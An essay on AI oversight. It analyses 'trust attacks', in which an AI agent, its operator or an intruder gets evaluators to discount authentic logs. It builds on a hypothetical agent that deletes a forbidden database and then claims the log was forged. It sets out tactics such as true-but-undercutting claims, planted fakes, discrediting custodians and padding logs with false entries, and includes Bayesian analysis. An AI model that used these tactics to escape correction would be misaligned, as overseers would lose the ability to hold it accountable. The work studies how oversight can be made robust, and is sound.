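# Can AI oversight survive attacks on trust in evidence?

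## How AI oversight depends on records

AI oversight means checking what an AI system does and intervening when it does something wrong. The overseers may be staff of the company that runs the system, outside auditors, regulators, or other AI models that screen more activity than people have time to read. Nearly all of them examine records rather than watching the system while it works. A record is anything that someone keeps of what the system did or computed. The evaluator is the person or model that judges a record and decides what follows from it.

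Records matter most for AI agents, systems that pursue a goal in a loop. They take an action, such as running code, querying a database or sending email, then look at the result and act again. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that one task can involve thousands of actions and that the final result doesn't show most of them. A coding agent that fails because of a syntax error gets the same score as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the codebase. In a simulated airline help desk, two models had about the same reliability score, but in the logs one was roughly four times as likely to let a customer talk it into breaking company policy.

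Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, measured how much a record helps the person or model reading it. They gave three AI models the records of coding agents' runs and asked what fault each agent had tried to fix. The models named the fault in 91, 74 and 81 percent of runs. Given only the finished code, none did so in more than 17 percent. Automated auditing tools also depend on records by design. All ten evaluation modules in *AgentAudit* (2026) use only the recorded trace of a run.

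Suppose a company runs an agent that answers customer-service requests. Its instructions let it read the customer database but forbid it to change anything. One morning, the company finds that the database has been deleted. A log shows that the agent sent the deletion command at 2:14 a.m., but nobody was watching at the time. An investigator has to decide whether the agent did it and whether it may go back to work, with little evidence besides the log.

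### From the event to the decision

Before anyone acts on an event, a record of it is captured, stored, selected, presented and judged. A different party can control each step.

Capture is when software records that the event occurred. For an agent, this software is usually the harness, the code that passes messages between the model and its tools. Dai and colleagues inspected sixteen agent frameworks and found that only the harness writes the record in every one, so anything it doesn't write down is lost. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, accepts a single tool call per turn. When a model sends several at once, the harness rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, content went missing either in this way or after a call with an invalid argument, and the resulting records looked complete. A record can also have too little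 detail to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that notes a database call but omits the query and the data it returned. Such an entry at 2:14 a.m. could fit either a routine lookup or a deletion.

A record's custodian is whoever makes or keeps it, and could therefore have altered it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses it lists and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers, the organisations that use such systems, must keep the logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The same condition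 applies to providers, the companies that supply the systems, according to *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act. The party whose agent is under suspicion will therefore often be the lawful custodian of the evidence.

No one reads every stored record, so people or software choose which ones to examine. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide led by the UK AI Security Institute, describes removing incomplete runs, sampling some of the rest for close reading and searching the remainder with automated scanners. In its worked example, a scanner that looked for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed refusals that models had phrased differently. Removing incomplete runs is sensible, but an agent that wrecks its own environment may leave an incomplete run, which this step would remove.

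Evaluators see an edited version of whatever records are selected. The AI auditor in *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) could draw at most two sample runs per request, and long passages were cut short unless it asked for them in full. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes different views of the same record for users, developers, auditors and the people affected by an action. Under this proposal, a customer whose data was in the missing database would learn what happened to their own data, who was responsible and how to seek a remedy, but would not see the rest of the record.

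The next step is judgment, and evaluators do not always know what their verdicts rest on. When Dai and colleagues asked their three models how much of the evidence they had cited came from something other than the agent's own words, the models overstated the share by 18 to 55 percentage points. The last step is to intervene or decide to leave the agent running. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) maps oversight as a flow of data between an AI system, its overseers and their managers, and lists shutting the system down and correcting its parameters among the possible interventions.

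### Four kinds of record

A transcript is the sequence of messages that pass into and out of a model, including instructions, replies, tool calls, their results and sometimes the model's written reasoning. The operator, the organisation that runs the agent, is normally the custodian because its harness writes the file. A second copy often exists when the operator rents the model from another company, the provider, because every message passes through the provider's servers. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs.

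System logs come from the machines around the model, such as a database server or a mail gateway, and record commands, timestamps, file changes and error codes. In an invented teaching case from Zhao and colleagues, a firm's agent sends email, and the agent, the server that issues permissions and the gateway that delivers the mail each keep a separate log. This is better than relying on one log, since the agent cannot edit the gateway's. But the firm's departments export all three files, so to an outside investigator they have a single custodian.

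Debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems defend opposing answers before a judge, and their written argument is called the debate exchange. The laboratory that stages the debate usually keeps the exchange, which can be a good record of what the debaters claimed. But when a debater quotes a log as support, the judge is also relying on the log, which has its own custodian.

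An interpretability output describes a model's internal state. It might show, for instance, that a numerical pattern researchers associate with deception was active while the model wrote a certain sentence. Producing such an output requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. For most commercial models, only the developer has that access, so the developer both produces and keeps the output, and may have a lot at stake in what it shows. If the weights are public, anyone with the same input can reproduce the output.

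### Authenticity, integrity, accuracy and completeness

People who call a log trustworthy may mean that it has any of four properties, and a log can have some of these without the others.

A record is authentic if it comes from the source and time on its label. In *Diplomatics*, a history of the science of judging documents, Duranti (1989) recounts that the ancient world treated a document as authentic because a temple, public office or archive kept it, and that people eventually began to deposit forgeries there. Genuine documents were also rejected. In 1675 the scholar Daniel van Papenbroeck wrongly declared a charter of the Frankish king Dagobert I a forgery, which discredited all the charters of that dynasty. The Benedictine Jean Mabillon answered him six years later with a six-part treatise.

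Integrity means that the record has not changed since someone made or sealed it. Duranti (1999), in *Concepts and principles for the management of electronic records*, describes a case in which nobody could establish integrity. In 1996 a Canadian commission of inquiry into the deployment of troops to Somalia examined the message logs of the national defence headquarters and found empty entries and missing and duplicate serial numbers. Investigators never found evidence of tampering, but they could not rule it out, because the logging system had no standard procedures or audits, its security did not work, and staff tended to bypass it. The commissioners concluded that the logs were not a reliable record. Archivists such as Duranti treat protection from tampering as part of authenticity, but the two can be separated, since a log may come from the right machine and have lost three lines since.

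Accuracy means that a record's contents match what happened. A record can be authentic and still be inaccurate. Dai and colleagues altered a harness so that it falsified its record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The harness also sealed its record with a hash chain, which exposes later edits, and the seal verified on all 28. The records with the inserted sentence were authentic, because the harness had written them at the time shown, but they were false. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) describes this condition as "integrity-verifiable but semantically false".

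A forged record can also be accurate. If the company's log for the night of the deletion is lost, an engineer who watched the command go through on her screen might type up an entry with the right command and time, then pass it off as the machine's own output. An investigator who exposes the forgery still wouldn't know whether the agent deleted the database.

A record is complete if it contains everything it should. In the email case of Zhao and colleagues, the agent's log has valid signatures and lists three messages with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four. The signatures authenticate only the entries in the log, so they don't show whether a message was left out. The gateway's record doesn't establish who sent the fourth message, because a person may have used the same account.

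### Who might want the record disbelieved

An AI system can always influence its evaluator through its own words, because its replies fill much of the transcript and overseers may question it afterwards. Any other influence depends on its permissions. Ditz and colleagues warn about scheming systems, which covertly pursue aims their users do not share. Such a system could hide forbidden operations if it has write access to the log files, and it might find its overseers' credentials through badly secured tools. Brömme notes that even without scheming, the agent under evaluation may also be the component that reports its own actions.

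An operator can benefit from doubt about the evidence because a proven fault in its agent may lead to damages or lost customers. It usually has the most control over the records, since it configures capture, owns the storage and often picks the files that an investigator receives. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, considers the risk most acute when the workflow that benefits from a conclusion also generates or selects the evidence for it. An operator investigating its own agent closely fits that description. Brömme mentions inconspicuous ways to manipulate the record, such as delaying the seal on a log or sealing only the harmless records. Dai and colleagues tested a second log outside the harness's control and concede that it would prove nothing if the operator rewrote it. The model provider's copies are harder for the operator to deal with because it cannot change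 them.

An outsider, such as a criminal group, a rival or a foreign government, may be able to cause an incident just by sending the agent text. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, which can steer it into operations its operator forbade. To access the records, the outsider needs a login or an accomplice. Ditz and colleagues describe attackers stealing credentials and bribing or coercing overseers who can alter log files. A break-in also gives people a reason to doubt records that the intruder never opened.

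### The disputed log

The investigator asks the agent about the 2:14 log entry. The agent answers that it never sent the command and that someone forged the log. In another version, customers are demanding compensation from the company, and its lawyers suggest that an intruder planted the entry. Both the agent and the company can make these claims without access to any files.

The agent's denial could be true. An engineer who deleted the database by accident would have a motive to blame the agent, and could alter the log if they had write access to the server. The investigator can search the log for gaps and oddities, but a careful forger would not leave any, so finding none does not prove the log is genuine. The Canadian commissioners refused to rely on their logs even though tampering had not been proved, but they had missing serial numbers as grounds for doubt. The investigator has only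 the agent's denial, and must still decide whether to put the agent back to work.

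## Attacking the evidence instead of the belief

When asked about the 2:14 entry, the agent said that it never sent the command and that someone forged the log. The second claim is about the evidence rather than what happened that night, and it can do damage even if nobody believes the first. An investigator who thinks the agent lies whenever lying helps it may still wonder who else could have written the entry.

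Philosophers have terms for this difference. Much ordinary reasoning is defeasible, which means that new information can oblige a person to give up a conclusion without giving up the evidence that led to it. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* calls such information a defeater and illustrates two kinds with swans. Someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then tells her that some are not. His statement is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think that a conclusion is false. Next Simon, whom she considers very reliable, tells her that Herbert is incompetent. Simon doesn't dispute Herbert's claim about swans, and Herbert could be right by accident, but she can no longer conclude that the claim is true because Herbert made it. Simon has given her an undercutting defeater, a reason to think that the evidence does not support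 the conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true.

The investigator concludes from the log entry that the agent sent the command, relying on a background belief that this server's logs usually match what happened. If the model provider's own copies of that night's messages contained no deletion command, they would rebut the conclusion. Learning that six engineers could edit the log file by hand would instead undercut the inference from the log entry. The agent might still have deleted the database, but the entry would be weaker evidence that it did.

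Rebuttal works in both directions. If two equally trusted people come in from outside, and one says it is raining and the other says it isn't, Pollock advises believing neither. Undercutting works in only one direction. The fact that six engineers had access is a reason to doubt the log entry, but the entry is no reason to doubt that they had access. New evidence can defeat an undercutting defeater and restore the original argument's force. If login records show that none of the six engineers logged in to the server that week, the 2:14 entry counts for about as much as before, provided that the investigator trusts the login records and their custodian.

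An attacker can succeed by weakening the log as evidence, without making it worthless. McGrath, in *Undercutting Defeat*, counts a mere reduction in support as defeat, and a reduction is enough if it leaves the evidence too weak for the decision at hand. *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters* (2018) discusses the philosopher Scott Sturgeon's view that an undercutting defeater has force only together with a belief about what one's conclusion rests on. For example, an investigator who had relied on the provider's copies would have no reason to care who could edit the company's log. This is a problem for AI evaluators, because the models Dai and colleagues questioned were wrong about how much of their evidence came from the agent's own words. An evaluator that misjudges what its conclusion rests on may drop that conclusion even when it still has good support.

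### What counts as a trust attack

A trust attack is an attempt to make an evaluator discount authentic evidence without offering evidence for a rival account. The attacker tries to supply an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion drawn from it.

Whether a remark is a trust attack depends on a fact that the evaluator usually cannot see. The agent's claim that the 2:14 entry was forged is an attack if the entry is genuine, but a correct warning if an engineer typed it. The speaker's intention also matters. An engineer who remembers a bug in the logging software and asks for a check wants the log to get the weight it deserves, while the company's lawyers want it to get less, whatever a check would show.

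The definition excludes rebuttal, which offers a rival account of what happened. If the agent produced a second log that placed the deletion in an engineer's session, it would be giving evidence for its account, and the investigator could examine that log and perhaps show that it was false. A bare denial is also a rebuttal, but only the agent's word supports it.

The agent's word is also a poor basis for an undercutting defeater. Simon's remark counts because his listener considers him reliable, whereas the agent is under suspicion. But the agent can make claims that the investigator can check without trusting it. For example, "Anyone with write access could have typed that line" is true and takes a minute to confirm. A skilled trust attack may therefore contain no false statements, so a method that looks for lies could miss it.

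Lawyers see the same move in disputes over video and audio. Dashti (2026), writing about the International Criminal Court in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, uses "synthetic doubt" for an objection that a digital exhibit may be AI-generated. For example, a commander faced with a recording of an unlawful order may say that someone cloned his voice. The term includes honest objections, and it covers only AI fabrication, although a line in a log can be forged with a text editor. Dashti traces the problem to what the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend. This is what a wrongdoer gains by calling authentic evidence fake when fakes are common, and a trust attack is one way to seek that gain.

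### Attacks that resemble it

Deception gives the investigator a false account of events. An agent that reports that it ran a routine backup at 2:14 wants her to believe something specific, so it commits itself to details she can compare with other records. A successful attack on her trust in the evidence leaves her with no new belief about what happened and much less to check.

An agent with write access might instead delete the 2:14 line or change its time. That destroys the log's integrity, but a tamper-evident log might expose the edit, because anyone who holds an earlier fingerprint of the log can detect later changes. A trust attack leaves the file unchanged, so there is no edit to detect, and an evaluator who later regains confidence in the log can still use everything in it.

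The company could also answer a request for its logs with forty million lines the day before the deadline. Anyone who found the entry would still believe it, because flooding exhausts people's attention without making any record less credible. Dykstra describes attacks of this type on human supervisors, in which adversaries time their actions to coincide with a flood of alerts or exploit people who are tired from approving many small changes.

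Trust attacks are hardest to distinguish from persuasion about what a genuine record means. Suppose the agent admits sending the command but argues that an instruction to "clean up old tables" covered it. This argument can also be an undercutting defeater, because it attacks the investigator's inference from "the agent sent the command" to "the agent broke its rules". A trust attack targets the earlier inference, from the record to the event. The difference matters in practice because better authentication would help settle a dispute about forgery but not one about what the instruction permitted.

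### Planted fakes and discredited custodians

Suppose an intruder plants a dozen crudely forged logs on the company's server, with dates in the wrong format, and wants the investigator to find them. The intruder wants the investigator to conclude that people forge logs on this server, not to believe what the files say. This makes it a trust attack, though it looks like deception because each file describes a false event. It is an unusually strong trust attack because people really have forged logs on the server, which is a real reason to doubt the genuine entry.

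*Real Fakes*, an article on online misinformation, separates fakes that promote false beliefs or suppress true ones from fakes that undermine warrant, which is roughly whatever makes a true belief count as knowledge. After the intruder plants the fakes, the investigator might still correctly believe that the agent deleted the database, but no longer know it. The intruder needs access to plant them, however, and may leave traces. Crude fakes can also backfire. If all twelve have the wrong date format, the investigator can check entries for that error, and the 2:14 entry will pass.

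Another hard case is an attack on the custodian. The company's lawyers might spread a story that the administrator of the log server once falsified his expenses. This resembles Simon's remark about Herbert, except that it casts doubt on every record the administrator has kept. If the story is false, the lawyers have lied about the world, but spreading it is still a trust attack. The account of events in the definition has to be the account of the event under investigation, and the lie offers no rival account of who deleted the database. If the story is true and bears on how the administrator handles logs, raising it may be fair criticism. Either way, it gives no reason to doubt the provider's copies, which he never touched.

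A custodian can also discredit itself. The company might truthfully tell the investigator that its logs are badly kept, that staff share passwords and that nobody can tell who wrote which entry. This admission is convenient when the company's own agent is under suspicion. If the entry is authentic and the company wants it discounted, the admission is a trust attack, even though it is true and seems to go against the company's interest. The Canadian commissioners who investigated the Somalia deployment had to set aside military logs for similar defects, without anyone needing to attack them. An operator that expects trouble from its agents therefore has a reason to keep poor logs.

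### What a recording is worth once fakes are cheap

Philosophers came to these questions through deepfakes, which are realistic videos or audio recordings, made with machine learning, of people doing or saying things they never did. Don Fallis argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes reduce how much information videos carry. He uses Brian Skyrms's account of information, in which, roughly, a signal carries information about a state of affairs to the extent that receiving it changes the probability of that state. When convincing fakes were expensive, a video of a minister taking a bribe made the bribe far more probable. If anyone can fake the same video, seeing it changes the probability less. Authentic videos lose information too, because a viewer who can't tell them from fakes receives the same signal from both.

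Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) reported Fallis's view that when deepfakes are cheap and easy to make, a video would prove no more than a drawing. In *Seeing is not believing*, Fallis explains that this would be harmful because people lack the time and energy to verify everything, so they need some sources they can trust without checking. Overseers with thousands of transcripts to read also need such sources.

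Fallis's account fits planted fakes well but bare accusations poorly. If the information in a log depends on how often people actually forge such logs, an accusation doesn't change that information. It can only change the evaluator's estimate of how common forgery is, and an evaluator with good figures could ignore it. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, by contrast, warns that the mere possibility of fakery may linger in viewers' minds, and that any loss of trust weakens the justification that videos provide as a whole. On that view, talk of forgery could do harm even where forgery is rare.

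Rini (2019) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that recordings support testimony, the knowledge people get from one another's word, in two ways. First, a recording can correct a false statement. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, then had to hand over a tape of himself ordering the CIA to interfere with the investigation, and resigned within weeks. The second effect, which Rini considers more important, is that people speak more carefully because they know someone might be recording. This gives listeners a reason to trust what they hear even when no recording exists. If speakers learn that they can disown any recording, the incentive to be careful weakens and ordinary testimony becomes less reliable.

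Rini gives an example of a trust attack that failed. In 2018 a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, of sexual harassment and released an audio recording. Fukuda said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, because he only heard his own voice through his body. The public was not convinced, and he soon resigned. He offered no other account of who was speaking, and voice cloning was not yet a familiar excuse.

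Rini's point also applies to AI agents, which often report on their own work. An overseer can give an agent's report some credence partly because a log could contradict it. An agent that could expect to convince the overseer to dismiss the log would have less to lose from a false report.

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, thinks that fears about deepfakes rest on a mistaken picture of why people trust recordings. Rini holds that videos have so far let viewers learn about an event almost as if they had seen it, without relying on anyone's honesty, and that deepfakes would change this in kind. Fallis thinks the change is one of degree. Habgood-Coote agrees with Fallis on this point because he denies that recordings ever worked without reliance on other people. He borrows the philosopher Sandy Goldberg's idea that anyone who reads a thermometer depends on the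 people who design, make and maintain thermometers. He also draws on Dominic Lopes's observation that news photographs kept their standing after digital editing made manipulation easy, because the profession punishes manipulation.

The history Habgood-Coote recounts supports his argument. In 1869, after the trial of a photographer who sold pictures of ghosts, a New York newspaper asked who could now trust a photograph. Two years later Eugène Appert sold staged photographs of atrocities by the Paris Commune, which he made by putting the heads of Communards on actors' bodies. American newspapers of the period routinely altered pictures. Trust in press photography came later, when journalists began to treat faking as a breach of professional standards. Habgood-Coote concludes that norms deserve at least as much attention as detection software.

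This is persuasive about photographs but less reassuring about AI logs. Part of his case was that deepfakes were still bad in 2022, when one of Volodymyr Zelensky showed his head off-centre on his neck. That point is weaker now, and it never applied to log files, which are easy to forge convincingly. His main argument gives AI overseers little to rely on yet. Newspaper photographers had a professional identity to protect, whereas the typical agent log comes from a harness whose omissions few people have examined, and is held by an operator who may be a party to the dispute. If trust in records depends on the practice of keeping them well, trust in agent logs is easy to attack, because that practice is still new and uneven.

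### Where security research places the threat

Security engineers often sort threats with STRIDE, a checklist that covers spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Repudiation usually means denying having done or said something that an opponent cannot prove, which is close to what the agent is doing. Ditz and colleagues, most of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, applied STRIDE to human oversight in 2025 and used the word differently. In their analysis, repudiation means carrying out prohibited operations, often where a system fails to track them. The culprit, such as a scheming model or a bribed overseer, may then alter the log files. In their worked example, a patient at an eye clinic plugs a device into the doctor's computer, and the device types commands by itself. None of these scenarios involves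 someone calling an authentic, intact log a forgery.

The defences they list against repudiation are red teaming (simulated attacks by an independent group), transparency, and training against coercion and bribery. They use "transparency" to mean information about a system's components, training data and development, which would not establish who wrote a line in a log. But they also want to protect what they call epistemic access, which means that overseers understand the AI system well enough to oversee it. A trust attack can take away some of that understanding while leaving every file intact.

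Dykstra comes closer, with a taxonomy that includes attacks on evidence alongside attacks on intent, delegated authority and human comprehension. An adversary may behave in ways that look harmless in the data a system collects, poison the material an automated summary draws on, or exploit the gap between a narrow finding and a broad conclusion. For instance, tests of an update to an insulin delivery system might show that a security flaw is gone, but not how the new code behaves when a patient's glucose is low. In all these cases the attacker benefits because the evaluator trusts the evidence too much, and Dykstra does not discuss attackers who benefit from too little trust.

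It would still help to decouple evidence from action, one of Dykstra's remedies, so that an agent does not control the material others use to judge it. Whoever keeps the evidence must be independent of the agent, and Dykstra doesn't count two models as independent if they have the same prompts, tools, data and incentives. If an outside party with no stake had kept the 2:14 log, the agent would have to explain why that party would forge it.

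### The argument that oversight fails

The case that trust attacks defeat oversight has five premises:

1. The oversight scheme acts on judgments of records.
2. Those judgments depend on the evaluator's confidence that the records are authentic.
3. An adversary can lower that confidence more cheaply than overseers can restore it.
4. Below some level of confidence, the scheme falls back on its default, which is what it does when the evaluator cannot decide whether to trust the record.
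5. The default favours the adversary.

Therefore the scheme fails, although nobody gave the evaluator a false account of events.

Suppose a company's policy is to return an agent to work unless someone proves a fault. The investigator can't decide whether the log is genuine, so the agent goes back to work, even though she never believed that an engineer deleted the database.

The first premise is untrue of controls that work without anyone's judgment. If the agent's account had allowed it only to read the database, the server would have refused the deletion command and there would have been nothing to investigate. Dykstra recommends limits like this, which people set in advance and the agent cannot change. But people decide how much authority to give an agent partly from records of its past conduct, so a trust attack could still affect those decisions, though more slowly.

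The second premise is weaker when an evaluator can reproduce a result instead of trusting its source. For example, anyone can run a model with public weights on the same input. In other cases the premise holds to some degree, and how much doubt about authenticity should lower confidence in a conclusion is a question of probability.

Dashti gives good reasons for the third premise. Authenticating a digital exhibit can require the original file, the device, platform records, specialist software and expert testimony, while an objection takes one sentence and can be raised against almost any exhibit. The expense can also hurt honest objectors, because a defence team without money may be unable to expose a forged video. Besides this difference in effort, the conclusion requires confidence to end up below the critical level, and an overseer with a large budget, or one who paid for good logging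 before the dispute began, may be able to keep it above that level. Whether easy accusations lower people's confidence at all is a question for experiments.

The fourth premise can do harm even if the overseers eventually win. Dashti points out that an objection may help whoever raises it even if it doesn't persuade the judges, because it causes delay and costly disputes between experts. If authenticating the log takes three months, the scheme may run on its default for that long.

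The fifth premise depends on who the adversary is. Dykstra proposes that an agent's authority should shrink as the evidence about it gets thinner. Under that rule, an agent that casts doubt on its own logs loses permissions, so it has little reason to try. But a criminal group would have a reason to cast doubt on the logs of the agent that guards a company's network, because that agent would then lose its power to block them.

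## How much a record is worth when it might be forged

The second premise of the argument that trust attacks defeat oversight is that judgments of records depend on confidence that the records are authentic. How much they should depend on that confidence can be calculated, and the answer varies greatly with who keeps the records.

Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence. In its odds form, the odds on a claim after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the chance of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

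Suppose that before opening the log, the investigator puts the chance that the agent deleted the database at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. She also knows that if nobody interferes with the logging software, the chance of an entry naming the agent is 90 percent if it deleted the database and 1 percent if it didn't, because another program may have used the agent's credentials. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.01, or 90. Finding such an entry therefore raises the odds to 10 to 1, a probability of 91 percent. These figures are invented to show how the result depends on them.

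Forgery adds another way for the entry to arise. Let f be the probability that someone has compromised the channel the record came through and can make it contain anything. Let a and b be the chances that a sound channel yields an incriminating record if the agent is guilty and if it is innocent, and let g be the chance that a compromised channel yields one. The likelihood ratio becomes:

((1 − f)a + fg) / ((1 − f)b + fg)

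The term fg is the same in the numerator and denominator because a forger can write the entry whatever the agent did. With a and g at 0.9 and b at 0.01, the ratio falls from 90 to about 48 when f is 1 percent, 9 when f is 10 percent and 2 when f is 50 percent. The probability of guilt falls from 91 percent to 84, 50 and 18 percent, respectively.

A 10 percent chance of forgery makes an incriminating entry much weaker evidence. In 10,000 incidents like this one, the agent is guilty in 1,000, and 900 of those leave an incriminating entry. It is innocent in the other 9,000. Errors in sound channels produce an incriminating entry in 81 of these, and forgers produce one in 810. The entry therefore appears in 1,791 incidents, and the agent is guilty in only about half of them.

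However high f goes, the probability of guilt never drops below the investigator's initial 10 percent, because possible forgery weakens the entry as evidence of guilt but isn't evidence of innocence. The same attack would therefore help an agent less if she already had good reason to suspect it. If she had started at 50 percent, a 10 percent chance of forgery would have left her at 90 percent.

A more precise log would hardly help. With f at 10 percent, using better software to cut the chance of an accidental false entry from one in a hundred to one in a billion would raise the likelihood ratio only from 9 to 10, because forgers already produce nearly all the false entries. Lawyers have met the same problem with DNA evidence. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Presentation of DNA evidence* reports a suggestion that match probabilities are irrelevant, or unfairly prejudicial, when they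 are far smaller than the chance of tampering, contamination or laboratory error.

*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares, 2022) replies to Fallis that deepfakes may pose a negligible threat even if they make false positives more likely. That is plausible where honest errors are already common. If b were 10 percent, a 1 percent chance of forgery would lower the likelihood ratio only from 9 to 8.3. The reply is less reassuring for machine logs, which overseers value because they are rarely wrong by accident.

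In practice the investigator doesn't know f. If she starts out thinking that 1 percent and 50 percent are equally likely, her probability of guilt after reading the entry should be about 30 percent, well below the midpoint between 84 and 18. This is because incriminating entries are more common where forgery is common, so the entry itself is evidence that this server is insecure. An attacker can therefore weaken the evidence a lot just by making a high rate of forgery look possible.

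*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) illustrates this double effect with a reader who sees an acquaintance endorse the claim that vaccination causes autism. She should trust the acquaintance less, and if she had considered the acquaintance highly reliable, she should also believe the claim a little more. With f at 10 percent, the 2:14 entry raises both the probability of guilt and the probability that someone has compromised the log from 10 percent to 50.

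### A second record

Suppose the model provider's copies of that night's messages also contain the deletion command, and that this second record has the same error rates and the same 10 percent chance of compromise. If forging both records would take two unrelated break-ins, the investigator can multiply their likelihood ratios. The product is about 83, which brings the probability of guilt back to 90 percent. If the second record is instead a backup on another server run by the same administrator, a single compromise is enough to forge both, and the probability reaches only 53 percent.

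| Chance of compromise (f) | Guilt, one record | Guilt, two records, separate compromises | Guilt, two records, one compromise covers both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 84% | 99.6% | 92% |
| 10% | 50% | 90% | 53% |
| 50% | 18% | 30% | 18% |

If separate custodians hold the two records, forging both takes two break-ins, which has a probability of 1 percent. If one custodian holds both, a single break-in is enough, and the probability is 10 percent. Further copies from the same channel add almost nothing. In this example, their combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by f, which is 10, and two records already bring it to 9.99. A thousand backups would leave the investigator 53 percent confident, while a third record from a third independent custodian would raise her confidence to 99 percent.

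Even 53 percent is slightly too high, because it assumes that whoever controls the channel has an independent 90 percent chance of producing each record. If a forger always alters both files or neither, the backup adds nothing and the probability stays at 50 percent.

Most real custody arrangements fall between these cases. Suppose that, besides the two separate risks, there is a 1 percent chance that one person gained access to both the company's log and the provider's copies, perhaps by bribing someone at each. That lowers the probability of guilt from 90 percent to about 83 percent.

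Sources can also share a fault without any forgery. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) examines eleven exit polls from India's 2024 general election. On average the polls gave the governing alliance 366 seats, but it won 293. The average was 73 seats too high, although the standard deviation among the polls was only 22. The pollsters may have used the same methods or the same past results, or adjusted their figures to avoid being wrong alone. Logs from the same harness can likewise agree because they share a fault.

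A signature doesn't make a record independent if the party under suspicion holds the signing key. *PCM* (2026) proposes a protocol for messages between AI agents and reports tests with 712 false messages. When the sender's signature was the only safeguard, receivers accepted 90 percent of them, because a lying sender can still sign its messages. Under the proposed protocol, in which messages carry evidence that the receiver can check, receivers accepted ten, all of which relied on out-of-date evidence, and marked another 76 as unproven.

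### Random errors and deliberate ones

In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann reach a result that seems to contradict this advice about custody. In their model, an instrument either always reports the truth or is a randomizer, which gives a positive report with a fixed probability whatever the truth is. For a direct report on the hypothesis, this is the formula above with a at 1 and b at 0. Two positive reports from independent instruments usually confirm the hypothesis more strongly than two from a single instrument. The single instrument does better when the chance that an instrument is a randomizer, multiplied by the chance that a randomizer gives a negative report, is more than one half.

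Suppose an instrument has an 80 percent chance of being unreliable, and an unreliable one gives positive reports at random, 20 percent of the time. Two positive reports have a likelihood ratio of about 5 if they come from separate instruments and about 7 if they come from the same one. An unreliable instrument would seldom give two positives in a row, so the repetition is evidence that the instrument works.

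The investigator can't reason this way about a forger, who would make sure the second entry agreed with the first. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, makes a similar objection about science. A researcher who runs the same statistical command on the same data twice will get the same answer even if the method is bad, because unreliable methods tend to be biased in one direction. When Claveau models unreliable sources as systematically biased, independent sources regain their advantage over sources that are either all reliable or all unreliable. But when sources can be partly independent, more independence does not always bring stronger confirmation.

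Bovens and Hartmann also show that if a doubtful instrument confirms one prediction of a hypothesis and then a different one, the second positive report can make the hypothesis less probable. This tends to happen when the instrument is probably unreliable, unreliable instruments usually give positive reports, and the predictions were unlikely to come true even if the hypothesis was right. Suppose the log on a badly secured server records the agent causing the deletion, a data leak and a payroll error, all in one night. The investigator might reasonably trust it less than a log that recorded only the deletion. An intruder could therefore discredit a true entry about the agent by adding false ones.

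### What a denial adds

These calculations leave out the agent's statement that someone forged the log, which is also evidence. Its likelihood ratio is the chance that the agent would say this if the entry is forged, divided by the chance that it would say this if the entry is genuine. If the agent would deny the entry in either case, the ratio is 1 and the denial should not change the investigator's beliefs, though she would learn more if the agent didn't deny it.

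Economists use "cheap talk" to mean costless claims that nobody can verify. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Sobel and Crawford (1982) analysed a sender who messages a less informed receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing strategy, the sender in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies. In the extreme case, where the sender wants the receiver to take the same action whatever the truth is, the message conveys no information in any equilibrium (Wolitzky, 2024, *Lecture 4* of an MIT course).

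Suppose an agent wants to go back to work whether or not it deleted the database. If a particular statement made the investigator more likely to let it return, guilty and innocent agents would both make that statement, so she would learn nothing from it. An agent's statements can be informative when its interests partly match the investigator's. For example, an agent that also cared about protecting the company's data might report real forgeries and admit when entries are genuine.

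A denial that doesn't sway a rational investigator can still be useful, because she may not be its only audience. Dashti notes that in international criminal trials, a claim of fabrication can give people who benefit from uncertainty language for public denial.

### Denials that cost something

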